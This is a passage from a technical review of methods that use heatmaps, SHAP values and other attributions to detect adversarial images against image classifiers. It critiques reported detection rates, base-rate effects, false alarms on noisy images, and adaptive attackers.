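Sim and Song also tested their detector against AutoAttack, a standard collection of four attacks, using 2,500 ordinary and 2,500 adversarial images, and caught more than 93%. The perturbation limit was 0.3, or about 77 of 255 grey levels, nearly ten times the limit of 8 in their FGSM and PGD tests. A person would notice most changes of that size, although Sim and Song present this as a real-world test. None of the attacks was designed to evade the detector.

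One could measure what the heatmaps contribute by flagging every image on which labels A and B disagree and comparing the results with the full detector's. A stricter test would use only those images and check whether the silhouette coefficient can separate the adversarial ones from ordinary ones that a classifier got wrong. Sim and Song report neither test.

### Heatmaps and attention maps in vision transformers

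In *Unsupervised Adversarial Example Detection of Vision Transformers for Trustworthy Edge Computing*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) applied Grad-CAM to a vision transformer and observed different attribution maps for ordinary and adversarial images. They describe an adversarial image as a "feature shift" in the input that causes an "attention deviation" in the model, and propose a detector that captures this deviation. An unsupervised detector normally trains without labelled adversarial examples, which would avoid one weakness of Sim and Song's restorer. But the abstract gives no detection or false-positive rates, and the comparison of paired and unpaired images showed that a difference between maps is not enough to make a usable detector.

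Attention layers make a transformer's heatmap harder to interpret, but this matters less for detection, which needs only a consistent difference between ordinary and adversarial images.

Other transformer detectors use the attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on every other token. *Protego* (2025) examined six attacks on three pre-trained transformers with attention rollout, which combines the weights of all the layers into one map, and with a version that also uses gradients. The attention regions differed between ordinary and adversarial images. A detector trained on the model's internal information had an AUC above 0.95 for each attack. This is strong evidence that the transformer's internal values contain traces of these attacks, but weaker evidence that the maps are useful for detection, because the token that a transformer uses for its prediction also contains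 information about the whole image.

*ViTGuard* (2024) approximates the original image by hiding parts of the incoming one and reconstructing them with a masked autoencoder, a network trained to fill in missing patches. It then runs the incoming and reconstructed images through the transformer and measures the L2 distance between their attention maps at a chosen layer. A second detector does the same with the CLS representation, the list of numbers that summarises the image for classification. A large distance in either suggests an attack.

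This design compares whole maps, so it can detect a change in attention even when the label stays the same. The tests covered attacks spread over the whole image, patch attacks designed for transformers, and attacks computed on a different model. *ViTGuard* also found that the deep layers often used to detect attacks on convolutional networks are not necessarily the best choice for transformers. A Grad-CAM detector that uses the last layer of a transformer by default may therefore be using the wrong layer.

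### Visible patches

A heatmap can show a sticker such as the "toaster" patch more clearly than a perturbation spread across the whole image. Suppose an attack raises the "toaster" logit by 10 in a network that ends with average pooling, and the heatmap has 7 by 7 cells. If the patch acts through four cells, it adds 2.5 to each. A perturbation that acts evenly through all 49 cells adds only about 0.2 to each, and rescaling the heatmap can remove an even rise altogether. Four cells that are much brighter than the rest remain visible after rescaling, and even a coarse grid can show a patch as large as one of its cells.

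A thin perturbation also tends to act through the parts of the image that already produced strong activations, so the heat can stay on the main object, as in the PGD examples from Kotyan and Vargas. A patch adds separate evidence, usually away from the main object, so the heat moves to a place where it looks odd.

In *Explanation-based Adversarial Detection with Noise Reduction*, Su, Yang and colleagues give one example of an image with an adversarial patch, where only the patch was visible in the attribution map. But they measured detection rates for other attacks, with perturbations limited by a norm.

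SentiNet, an early patch detector from 2018, uses Grad-CAM to find the region behind a prediction and then tests whether that region is a patch. The test is needed because heatmaps of ordinary images also have a hottest region. SentiNet cuts the region out and pastes it onto other, harmless images. If most of them change to the same label, the region is suspicious. However, a real object can also change some labels, and any pasted region hides part of the image beneath it. SentiNet therefore also pastes a meaningless pattern of the same shape to measure how much the covering alone lowers the classifier's confidence, and sets its threshold from the results for ordinary images.

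The experiment suits patches like the "toaster" sticker, which Brown and colleagues optimised to work in many different scenes. A patch made for a single photograph might not change the labels of other photographs, so SentiNet could miss it. The method also depends on the heatmap, because SentiNet pastes the wrong part of the image if Grad-CAM highlights the wrong region.

In a backdoor attack, someone adds poisoned images to the training set so that the classifier gives a chosen label whenever a small pattern, the trigger, appears. *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2022) found that attribution maps clearly highlighted the trigger in transformers but not in convolutional networks. *A Closer Look at Robustness of Vision Transformers to Backdoor* (Subramanya, 2024) reports the same difference. The 2022 paper used the map to cover the trigger and cancel its effect.

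The attacker alters the training data to make a trigger work, whereas an adversarial patch exploits a classifier that was trained normally. The failure with triggers in convolutional networks therefore does not contradict the visible patch in the example from Su and colleagues, but it does mean that a detector needs separate tests on each kind of attack and each kind of network.

Covering the hottest region is a simple defence, but it may change the label of an ordinary image just as it would that of an image with a patch. If a photograph contains one small bird, for example, the hottest region is probably the bird. A detector that flags any image whose label changes would raise most of its false alarms on photographs like this. A fair test should therefore include both ordinary images with small objects and images with patches, and measure how often the detector flags each kind.

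## Detecting adversarial images from SHAP values and related attributions

SHAP values give a detector information that a rescaled heatmap loses. Several detectors that use SHAP values or related attributions have a published AUC above 0.95. It is less clear how much the attributions contribute, because simpler quantities, such as the classifier's activations or its confidence, might work just as well.

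### SHAP signatures

Fidel, Bitton and Shabtai (2019), in *When Explainability Meets Adversarial Learning*, built a detector on the idea that an attack mainly changes fragile features and leaves sturdier ones alone. An adversarial image should then get its label from an unusual mix of features. They looked for this mix in the penultimate layer, whose neurons respond to high-level features of the image:

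1. They attacked the classifier with many combinations of attack method, norm, settings and target class, and kept the images that received the target label.
2. For each ordinary and adversarial image, they used DeepSHAP to compute how much every penultimate neuron contributes to the score of every class.
3. They joined these values into one list, the signature. The CIFAR-10 classifier, a ResNet-56, has 64 such neurons and ten classes, which makes 640 numbers. The MNIST classifier has 128 neurons, which makes 1,280.
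4. They trained a small neural network, with three hidden layers, to separate ordinary signatures from adversarial ones.

Each number in a signature belongs to a neuron and a class, not to a pixel, so the signature cannot show where in the image an attacker made changes. It also covers all the classes, whereas most attribution maps explain only the predicted one.

In the paper's main illustration, a PGD attack makes the classifier label an automobile "cat". Five neurons stand out in the signatures of ordinary automobiles, and two of them still stand out after the attack. The altered image's signature also contains part of a cluster of high values found in the signatures of ordinary cats. Fidel and colleagues suggest that the two remaining neurons represent robust automobile features and the new high values represent non-robust cat features, but they call this speculation.

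The detector's AUC was 0.966 on CIFAR-10 and 0.967 on MNIST when the training and test images came from the same attacks. To test it on unfamiliar attacks, Fidel and colleagues left out one combination of attack and norm at a time, trained the detector on the rest and tested it on the missing one. The AUCs were almost unchanged, at 0.965 on CIFAR-10 and 0.973 on MNIST.

These results are good evidence that the detector generalises to variants of the attacks in its training set, but weaker evidence that it generalises to new kinds of attack, because the training set could still include attacks similar to the one left out. If PGD under the L2 norm is left out, for example, the detector could still learn from PGD under another norm or from BIM, which is nearly the same attack.

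The choice of ordinary images may also have improved the results. The CIFAR-10 test used 9,339 of them, exactly the number out of 10,000 that a classifier with 93.39% accuracy labels correctly. The test therefore probably left out the ordinary images that the classifier mislabeled, which are likely to cause false alarms.

Fidel and colleagues left attackers who know about the detector to future work. They expected such attacks to be difficult because the computation of SHAP values is not differentiable, so an attacker could not simply follow a gradient.

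### What a signature adds to the activations

In both classifiers, a single linear layer turns the penultimate activations into logits. If $a_i$ is the activation of neuron *i* and $w_{ci}$ is its weight for class *c*, the logit is

$$Z_c = b_c + \sum_i w_{ci}\,a_i.$$

SHAP hides a neuron by replacing its activation with values from a set of background images. Let $\bar a_i$ be the neuron's average activation over that set. The neuron adds $w_{ci}\bar a_i$ to the expected logit when it is hidden and $w_{ci}a_i$ when it is visible. The other neurons add the same amount in both cases, so their terms cancel. The marginal contribution of neuron *i* is therefore the same for every coalition, and so is its average:

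$$\phi_{ci} = w_{ci}\,(a_i - \bar a_i).$$

Each SHAP value is the weight times the neuron's activation minus its average, with the subtraction done first. DeepSHAP gives the same values because its multiplier for a linear layer is the weight.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 and an average of 1, with weights of 0.5 for "cat", −0.25 for "automobile" and 0.1 for "truck". Its SHAP values are 1.0, −0.5 and 0.2. If the activation rises to 5, the SHAP values double to 2.0, −1.0 and 0.4. The values for one neuron keep the same proportions, so any one of them with a nonzero weight is enough to calculate the others and the activation. The 640 numbers in a CIFAR-10 signature therefore contain at most 64 independent quantities.

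The SHAP values for one class add up to its logit minus the average logit, so the signature also contains all ten logits. The signature is closely related to CAM because the 64 neurons of this ResNet are the averages of 64 feature maps. CAM adds up the weighted feature maps at each location, while the signature keeps the maps separate and averages each one over all locations.

The detector's first layer computes weighted sums of the values in the signature, and each of these is also a weighted sum of the 64 activations plus a constant. A detector with the same architecture trained on the activations could therefore compute the same outputs. Signatures contain no additional information, though they might make training easier because they scale each neuron's activation by its effect on the logits.

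Fidel and colleagues do not say whether they explained the logits or the softmax probabilities. If they explained the probabilities, a neuron's contribution depends on the other neurons and the simple formula no longer holds. In either case, the signature depends only on the activations, the classifier's weights and the background images. The weights and background images are the same for every incoming image, so two images with the same activations get the same signature. The best possible detector that uses activations must therefore be at least as good as the best one that uses signatures.

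The formula also weakens the argument that attackers who know about the detector would find SHAP values hard to handle. If the detector computes SHAP values for the logits, an attacker can differentiate the signature as easily as the activations.

Testing whether SHAP helps in practice would require training the same detector on SHAP signatures and on activations, using the same images. Fidel and colleagues do not report this test. They list published results for earlier detectors, including one that learned from internal activations and had an average accuracy of 87% on attacks it had trained on. The attacks were different, and the score is an accuracy rather than an AUC, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of SHAP. Saito and Wang trained their detector on SHAP values for pixels, but they did not compare it with one trained on activations either.

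Plots give some evidence that the activations alone would be enough to detect adversarial images on CIFAR-10. Fidel and colleagues plotted SHAP signatures in two dimensions and found ten clusters of ordinary images, one for each class, and a separate cluster of adversarial images. Bhusal and colleagues' 2024 paper on the PASA detector includes a similar plot made directly from penultimate activations, using 10,000 images and adversarial copies made with FGSM. Most of the adversarial CIFAR-10 images lay outside the region of the ordinary ones, but the two kinds overlapped on MNIST.

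### ML-LOO

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ML-LOO*, came closer to the missing comparison, because they tested an attribution-based detector against three activation-based ones on the same images. LOO stands for "leave one out". The method sets one input value at a time to zero and records how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

$$\phi_i = f(x)_c - f(x_{(i)})_c,$$

where $x_{(i)}$ is the image with value *i* hidden. Unlike a Shapley value, this score uses only the coalition in which everything else is visible.

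Yang and colleagues noticed that the scores of adversarial images are more spread out. They measure this with the interquartile range, the gap between the scores a quarter and three-quarters of the way up the sorted list. Here is an example with eight pixels:

| Image | Scores, sorted | Quartiles | Interquartile range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −0.01, 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.30 | 0 and 0.01 | 0.01 |
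| Adversarial | −0.20, −0.10, −0.10, 0, 0.05, 0.20, 0.20, 0.30 | −0.10 and 0.20 | 0.30 |

A threshold of 0.1 would flag only the adversarial image. The single score of 0.30 in the ordinary image doesn't affect the interquartile range, which excludes extreme values. The range also doesn't depend on location, so shuffling a map's pixels would leave it unchanged. Yang and colleagues also tried the standard deviation and the median absolute deviation, which did slightly worse.

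They suggest that attacks push images into an unstable region near the decision boundary. Low confidence alone could produce much of the same effect. Suppose there are only two classes and hiding a pixel lowers the predicted class's lead by 0.5 logits. If the lead was 0.5, the probability falls from 62% to 50%, and the pixel's score is 0.12. If the lead was 10, the same drop in logits hardly changes the probability, and the score is about 0.00003.

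This example would also explain why the method fails on high-confidence adversarial images. An attacker who pushes the wrong class far ahead of the others makes all the scores small again. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the interquartile range has this problem but give no figures for it. Others had already found the same problem in activation-based detectors.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues measure the spread at several layers ("ML" stands for "multi-layer"). For a neuron *n* inside the network, the score of input value *i* is the change in that neuron's output, $f_n(x) - f_n(x_{(i)})$. The detector computes the interquartile range for each neuron it uses and combines the ranges with logistic regression. This takes no extra runs of the classifier, since every run on a masked image already produces the intermediate outputs. Yang and colleagues expected the middle layers to show signs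 of uncertainty even when the final probability is high, because the effect of a perturbation builds up gradually from layer to layer.

The table gives AUCs for a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. The activation-based detectors use kernel density with Bayesian uncertainty (how typical the activations are, and how much the output varies under random changes to the network), local intrinsic dimension (how distances to neighbouring activations grow) and Mahalanobis distance (how far the activations lie from those of ordinary images). In the first two rows, each detector was trained on the attack named in the row. In the other rows, each was trained on a mixture of confidence levels from that attack.

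| Adversarial images | Kernel density and uncertainty | Local intrinsic dimension | Mahalanobis distance | ML-LOO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.623 | 0.990 | 0.962 | 0.995 |
| PGD | 0.834 | 0.970 | 0.958 | 0.999 |
| Carlini-Wagner, mixed confidence | 0.620 | 0.649 | 0.640 | 0.840 |
| Carlini-Wagner, low confidence | 0.623 | 0.445 | 0.641 | 0.711 |
| Carlini-Wagner, high confidence | 0.829 | 0.816 | 0.966 | 0.988 |
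| PGD, mixed confidence | 0.753 | 0.812 | 0.813 | 0.953 |
| PGD, low confidence | 0.606 | 0.578 | 0.578 | 0.767 |
| PGD, high confidence | 0.834 | 0.935 | 0.962 | 0.996 |

ML-LOO had the highest AUC in every row. Its lead over the best activation-based detector was only 0.005 on standard Carlini-Wagner images but 0.19 on the mixed ones. This is the best evidence in these studies that attributions can help detect adversarial images. However, the three other detectors reduce the activations to a few statistics, so a network trained on the full activations might do better. ML-LOO also benefits from thousands of masked copies of each image, which show how the activations respond to changes.

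Training ML-LOO on mixed confidence levels works for high-confidence images, but the resulting detector did poorly on low-confidence ones. Its AUC on low-confidence Carlini-Wagner images was 0.711, and at a 5% false-positive rate it detected only 21% of them. The version trained on standard Carlini-Wagner images had an AUC of 0.995. It was apparently tested on the same kind of image, since the kernel density detector's results are identical in the two tests. Much of ML-LOO's success therefore depends on how closely the training attacks match the test attacks.

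After training only on Carlini-Wagner images, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.992 on DeepFool and 0.994 on the Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's labels. All three attacks search for small changes that just cross the decision boundary. The AUC was lower on PGD images of mixed confidence (0.879) and on FGSM images (0.796), where a detector trained on FGSM had an AUC of 0.997. At a 1% false-positive rate, the detector trained on Carlini-Wagner images detected only 4% of the FGSM images.

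ML-LOO detected Carlini-Wagner images with an AUC of 0.958 when tested with a 121-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. But at a 1% false-positive rate, it caught only 7% of the Carlini-Wagner images.

On MNIST, the AUC was 1.000 for Carlini-Wagner, PGD and FGSM, but these results may have little to do with the classifier. Black pixels cover most of a typical MNIST image. If black has a value of zero, hiding a black pixel changes nothing, so its score is exactly zero at every neuron. When more than three-quarters of the pixels are black, the interquartile range of the scores is usually zero. An attack that changes pixels all over the image turns much of the background slightly grey, so the scores there are no longer exactly zero. A program that counted black pixels might detect these attacks equally well.

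### Gradient maps and autoencoders

ML-LOO and SHAP signatures both need adversarial images for training. Bhusal and colleagues list other detectors with the same requirement, including X-Ensemble and ExAD, which combine maps from several explanation methods. The detector Ko and Lim propose in *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* doesn't need adversarial images because it trains only on the maps of ordinary images.

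Their method uses the gradient of the predicted class's score with respect to the pixels. They sort the gradient maps of the MNIST training images by predicted class and train one autoencoder for each class to compress and rebuild its maps. For an incoming image, the detector computes the gradient map and passes it to the autoencoder for the predicted class. It flags the image if the rebuilt map differs from the original by more than a threshold.

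Using a separate autoencoder for each class is sensible because it keeps the detector from flagging differences between classes as signs of an attack. An image labelled "3" goes to an autoencoder trained only on ordinary maps for "3".

With a perturbation limit of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the average AUC was 0.958 for FGSM and 0.994 for both PGD and the momentum iterative method, a variant of FGSM that takes many steps and carries some of each step's direction into the next. With a limit of 0.05, the averages were above 0.95 for FGSM and above 0.97 for the other two. The same ten autoencoders were used for every attack.

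Ko and Lim also compared their detection accuracy with published figures for four other detectors, and theirs was the best or second best in each case. For FGSM at a limit of 0.1, their accuracy was 92.3%, against 95.1% for a detector that filters noise from the image. For PGD at the same limit, the figures were 98.4% and 97.2%. The noise filter therefore performed about as well without using the classifier's internal workings.

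All of these results come from MNIST, where ordinary gradient maps for one digit are probably more alike than maps for photographs of one class. A cat can appear at any size and position in a photograph, so an autoencoder would have to reconstruct a much wider range of maps. The AUCs do not show whether random noise of the same size as the adversarial perturbations would raise the reconstruction error.

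Ko and Lim argue that SHAP signatures rely on known attacks, which makes them worse at detecting unknown ones, and that explaining every class takes a lot of computation. The first criticism is reasonable in principle, but Fidel and colleagues reported about the same AUCs for attacks left out of training as for known ones. The second seems wrong for signatures that explain logits, because a CIFAR-10 image requires only subtracting 64 averages and doing 640 multiplications.

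### PASA

The PASA detector adds noise to an incoming image and measures how the classifier responds. Its name stands for "prediction and attribution sensitivity analysis". Bhusal and colleagues compute the logits and an integrated gradients map for the image *x*, add Gaussian noise to get a copy *x′*, and compute both again. Two numbers summarise the changes:

$$\delta_1 = \lVert Z(x') - Z(x)\rVert_1, \qquad \delta_2 = \lVert IG(x') - IG(x)\rVert_1.$$

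The L1 norm adds up the absolute changes, over all classes for δ₁ and over all input values for δ₂. Bhusal and colleagues used 5,000 ordinary images to set a threshold for each sum, so that it would wrongly flag 1%, 5% or 10% of a separate set of ordinary images.

Noise changed the logits and maps of adversarial images more than those of ordinary images on MNIST, but less on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that adversarial photographs lie far from the training data, in regions where more noise has little effect on the output, while ordinary photographs lie close to decision boundaries. *Beyond False Stability* found the reverse under strong noise, but it measured features in a different kind of model, so the two findings may not conflict. They still make it hard to predict whether a new classifier would be more or less sensitive to noise on adversarial images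 than on ordinary ones.

Setting up PASA for a new dataset would also require adversarial images. Its thresholds come from ordinary images alone, but Bhusal and colleagues chose the noise strength by trying several on both ordinary and adversarial images and keeping the one that gave the best detection. The chosen standard deviation was 0.5% of the range of pixel values on MNIST, 15% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 35% (about 89 of 255 grey levels) on ImageNet.

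The paper gives two conflicting rules for combining the thresholds. The first rejects an image if either number fails its threshold, and the second accepts an image if either number passes. If each test alone wrongly rejects 5% of ordinary images, the first rule rejects between 5% and 10% of them and the second rejects at most 5%.

It is not obvious that the attribution map adds much to the logits. For a classifier with one layer, $F(x) = H(w^\top x)$, and noise Δ, Bhusal and colleagues derive the approximation

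$$\delta_2 \approx |F(x')-F(x)|\;\frac{\sum_i |w_i\Delta_i|}{\left|\sum_i w_i\Delta_i\right|}.$$

They conclude that the change in the map is proportional to the change in the prediction, but the fraction also depends on the noise. In a purely linear classifier, the prediction changes by exactly $\sum_i w_i\Delta_i$. This cancels the denominator and leaves $\sum_i |w_i\Delta_i|$, which is the same for every image that gets the same noise. When *H* is curved, dividing the change in the prediction by $\sum_i w_i\Delta_i$ gives the average slope of *H* between the two images. The change in the map therefore measures how steep the classifier is near the image, which is related to the change in the logits but not the same as it.

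When tested separately on CIFAR-10, the logits worked better with a VGG network, while the maps worked better with a ResNet and did almost as well as the full detector. The two were about equal on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet, combining them was clearly better than using either alone, which is the best evidence that integrated gradients helps detection.

Bhusal and colleagues tested 14 combinations of attack and strength, using 1,000 correctly classified ordinary images and 1,000 adversarial images for each. They compared PASA with Feature Squeezing, MagNet (which rebuilds the image using networks trained on ordinary images and measures the error), and an unsupervised version of the interquartile-range detector that uses integrated gradients. The table gives the average AUCs.

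| Images and network | PASA | Interquartile range | MagNet | Feature Squeezing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.79 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.79 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

PASA did best on everything except MNIST, where all three other detectors in the table beat it. A fifth detector, which adds noise and checks only the softmax probabilities, averaged 0.75 on MNIST and no more than 0.54 elsewhere. PASA's lead over MagNet, which uses no explanations, was only 0.01 on CIFAR-10 with the VGG network but more than 0.4 on ImageNet.

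The averages hide large differences between attacks. On ImageNet with the ResNet and a perturbation limit of 8/255, the AUC was 0.97 for PGD, 0.65 for FGSM and 0.37 for BIM. PGD and BIM are almost the same attack, but PGD started from a random point and took 40 steps, while BIM took 10. If such details can move the AUC from near perfect to worse than chance, the result for one attack is a poor guide to the result for another. On CIFAR-10, the AUC for PGD limited by the L2 norm was only 0.59. The averages also include perturbations of up to 64/255, which are often visible and were usually easier for PASA to detect.

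When attackers tried to keep both the logits and the attribution map close to those of the original image, PASA's AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.98 to 0.69, and the attack still changed every label.

Yang and colleagues described the interquartile range of integrated gradients as competitive on CIFAR-10, though weaker than that of their own leave-one-out scores. The interquartile range did much worse in Bhusal and colleagues' tests, with an AUC of 0.55 for Carlini-Wagner images on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The two teams used different attack settings, which may explain some of the gap. In Bhusal and colleagues' tests, the statistic did well only on MNIST, as one would expect if it mainly responds to a disturbed black background. Even there, its AUC for the weakest BIM attack was 0.40.

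### SHAP in detectors from 2025 and 2026

*FeatureLens* (2025) uses SHAP to explain a detector of adversarial images rather than to supply its input. The detector applies simple models, such as boosted decision trees, to statistics of the image itself. SHAP values showed that measures of the image's frequencies and gradients, such as the share of mid-range frequencies, influenced the detector most, and a separate ranking of the features largely agreed. *FeatureLens* concludes that the detector picks up subtle traces the attack leaves in the image.

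This strengthens the suspicion that a detector trained on SHAP maps, such as Saito and Wang's, may only be recognising the attack's noise. Tests of SHAP detectors should therefore compare them with a detector that uses only image statistics.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-Based Attribution Fingerprinting* (2025) uses SHAP values as input to a detector, but for network traffic. It reports F1-scores above 0.99 for PGD and DeepFool attacks, so the detector missed few attacks and raised few false alarms. These scores are not a guide to performance on images, because a single pixel means little without its neighbours, while traffic records consist of distinct measurements.

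*EnsembleSHAP* (2026) explains classifiers that combine their predictions on many random subsets of the input, and aims to find the parts of the input that an attacker changed. It can certify, with 99% confidence in the default setting, that the explanation will include altered features if the attacker changes no more than a set number. The guarantee gets stronger as the explanation lists more features and weaker as the attacker changes more. The main experiments used text, with 10,000 random samples that each left out 80% of the features, but the paper also applies the method to adversarial patches on images. The guarantee is more useful for patches than for perturbations that change every pixel, because those leave no unaltered parts to tell apart from the altered ones.

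### Training needs and cost

| Detector | Training needs | Work for each image | Image datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP signatures, Fidel and colleagues | Ordinary and adversarial images from many attacks, about 30,000 for CIFAR-10 and 54,000 for MNIST | One run of the classifier and SHAP values for one layer | CIFAR-10, MNIST |
| ML-LOO, Yang and colleagues | 1,000 adversarial images and their originals for each attack | One run for each input value: 784 on MNIST, 3,072 on CIFAR | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 |
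| Gradient maps, Ko and Lim | Ordinary images only, with one autoencoder for each class | One forward and one backward pass, and one run of an autoencoder | MNIST |
| PASA, Bhusal and colleagues | 5,000 ordinary images for the thresholds, and adversarial images to choose the noise | Two sets of logits and two integrated gradients maps, about 0.016 seconds | MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet |

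Only PASA has results on full-size photographs. For ML-LOO, the number of classifier runs is a serious obstacle. Hiding the 150,528 input values of a 224 by 224 colour photograph one at a time would take about two and a half minutes at 1,000 runs per second. Hiding whole pixels would cut this to 50 seconds, and hiding superpixels would cut it much further, but Yang and colleagues did not test whether the spread of the scores would still reveal an attack. Superpixels would give a few hundred scores instead of many thousands, and each would measure the effect of a whole region.

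## What the reported detection rates mean in use

Most published tests use equal numbers of ordinary and adversarial images, and attacks that aren't designed to evade the detector. In use, almost all images are ordinary, some of them are blurred or noisy, and an attacker may have read about the detector. Each difference can make a detector less useful than one would expect from its AUC.

### What a high AUC leaves open

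A detector can have a good AUC but a poor true-positive rate at low false-positive rates, as the tests of PASA show. The table gives Bhusal and colleagues' results for PGD attacks with a perturbation limit of 8/255 on two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

| Classifier | AUC | Caught at 1% false positives | Caught at 5% | Caught at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 0.83 | 12.8% | 25.2% | 52.0% |
| VGG | 0.74 | 53.7% | 55.0% | 55.3% |

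PASA has a higher AUC on the ResNet than on the VGG network, but at a 1% false-positive rate it detects less than a quarter as many attacks on the ResNet. Anyone choosing a detector therefore needs to know its true-positive rate at the false-positive rate they can accept.

The false-positive rate may also change after the threshold is set. Bhusal and colleagues chose PASA's thresholds using one set of ordinary images, and they point out that a detector is very unlikely to have exactly the same false-positive rate on another set.

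### When one image in 10,000 is adversarial

Suppose a detector catches 90% of adversarial images and wrongly flags 5% of ordinary ones. If 100 images in a million are adversarial, the detector flags 90 of them, along with 49,995 of the 999,900 ordinary images. About one in 557 of its 50,085 alarms is correct.

In general, if a share π of the images is adversarial, the share of alarms that are correct is

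$$\frac{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR}}{\pi\,\mathrm{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\mathrm{FPR}},$$

where TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. The table shows this share for a detector that catches 90% of attacks.

| False-positive rate | Half of images adversarial | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 94.7% | 15.4% | 0.18% |
| 1% | 98.9% | 47.6% | 0.89% |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 90.1% | 8.3% |
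| 0.01% | 99.99% | 98.9% | 47.4% |

Catching more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are correct. If the detector caught all 100 adversarial images, one alarm in 501 would be correct instead of one in 557. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.009%, or one ordinary image in 11,000. A test with 1,000 ordinary images cannot confirm such a low rate, because a detector that raises no false alarms in that test could still have a false-positive rate of 0.3%.

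This problem is well known in computer security. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) argued that false alarms are the limiting factor for systems that detect network break-ins. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (Erbacher, 2022) found that most machine-learning detectors in that field still had false-positive rates of around one in 100, with rare exceptions at one in 1,000. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) lists the base-rate fallacy among the common pitfalls of security research.

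Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is particularly easy to misread because it depends on how common adversarial images are. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) reports precision on a test set that is half adversarial, with the threshold set for 2% false positives. A detector that caught 90% of attacks there would have a precision of about 98%. If one image in 10,000 were adversarial, the same detector's precision would be about 0.45%.

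Whether this makes a detector useless depends on what happens after an alarm. If the system only runs a slower second check, flagging 5% of images may be acceptable. If it rejects flagged images, it turns away one ordinary user in 20. Repeated alarms from one source are much more informative than a single alarm. If false alarms are independent, someone who submits ten ordinary images would almost never set off nine alarms at a 5% false-positive rate. They won't be independent if that person's camera produces the kind of image the detector tends to flag.

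### Adversarial or merely unusual

*Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) describes a detector that measures how several deepfake classifiers respond to controlled changes to an image. On a test set of 24,404 images, the detector almost always raised a false alarm on real photographs saved as low-quality JPEGs. The paper concludes that JPEG compression produces much the same instability that the detector is meant to pick up.

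Poor-quality images can cause most of the alarms even if they are a small share of all images. If 10% of ordinary images are of poor quality and the detector flags 90% of those and 5% of the rest, its overall false-positive rate is 13.5%. At that rate, only about one alarm in 1,500 would be correct in the example above.

Noise that doesn't change a classifier's prediction can still cause many false alarms. *Feature-Filter* (2021) added three kinds of such noise to ImageNet photographs, and its detector wrongly flagged between 19% and 24% of the noisy images as adversarial. With a looser criterion that considers the five most likely classes, it flagged between 5% and 7%.

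*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a better result, an AUC of 0.99 and an accuracy of 96.43% in a test with Gaussian noise. It concludes that its detector does not mistake natural corruptions for attacks, but its results table covers only Gaussian noise. CIFAR-C, the source of the test images, also includes blur, snow, fog and JPEG compression. The deepfake detector's trouble with JPEGs is a reason to test each type of corruption separately.

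*Detecting Adversaries, yet Faltering to Noise?* (2021) lists earlier detectors and marks several, including the one based on SHAP signatures, as untested on randomly noisy images. According to *Discerning the Chaos* (2024), almost all detectors only separate attacked images from unattacked ones, so they have no category for images compressed or brightened for harmless reasons.

To find out what a detector responds to, researchers need to test it on several kinds of images besides clean photographs and successful attacks:

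| Test images | What frequent alarms would suggest |
|---|---|
| Ordinary images that the classifier gets wrong | The detector responds to mistakes, whatever their cause |
| Ordinary images with random noise of the same size as the perturbation | It responds to noise |
| Attacked images whose label did not change | It responds to traces of the attack, not to a wrong decision |
| Blurred, compressed or foggy images | It responds to poor image quality |
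| Clear photographs of objects outside the classifier's classes | It responds to unfamiliar content |

*When Not to Classify* (2017) includes a careful noise control for FGSM. The researchers gave the noise the same mean and variance as the perturbations, retrained the classifier on noisy images so that it would be familiar with noise, and made new attacks against the retrained classifier. However, they added no noise in the CIFAR-10 tests because they considered colour photographs noisy already, so those tests cannot show whether the detector would flag a harmless image with extra noise.

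There may be no sharp boundary between adversarial images and noisy images that a classifier gets wrong. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, argue that the two are forms of the same phenomenon. *Utilizing Network Properties to Detect Erroneous Inputs* (2020) accordingly groups corrupted, unfamiliar and adversarial images together as inputs on which a classifier is likely to fail. An alarm on a badly blurred photograph may be useful to someone who only wants to know when to distrust the classifier, but it is a false alarm for someone who wants to know whether an attack is under way.

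### Attackers who know about the detector

A test with fixed attacks measures how often the detector flags those particular images. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for any image that both changes the label and passes the detector, and needs only one. Suppose 10,000 perturbations within the limit would change a photograph's label, and the detector would flag 99.9% of them. The other ten would pass. An attack that ignores the detector would probably find none of those ten, so a test based on that attack would make the detector look almost perfect.

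Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, say that testing only against attackers who don't know about the detector has very limited use. A detector that fails such a test is clearly inadequate, but passing is little evidence that it can withstand other attacks. They follow Kerckhoffs' principle, a long-standing rule in security, and assume that the attacker knows how the system works, including the detector's design. The defender may keep a small secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each image, if it is easy to replace and an attacker cannot work it out by querying the system.

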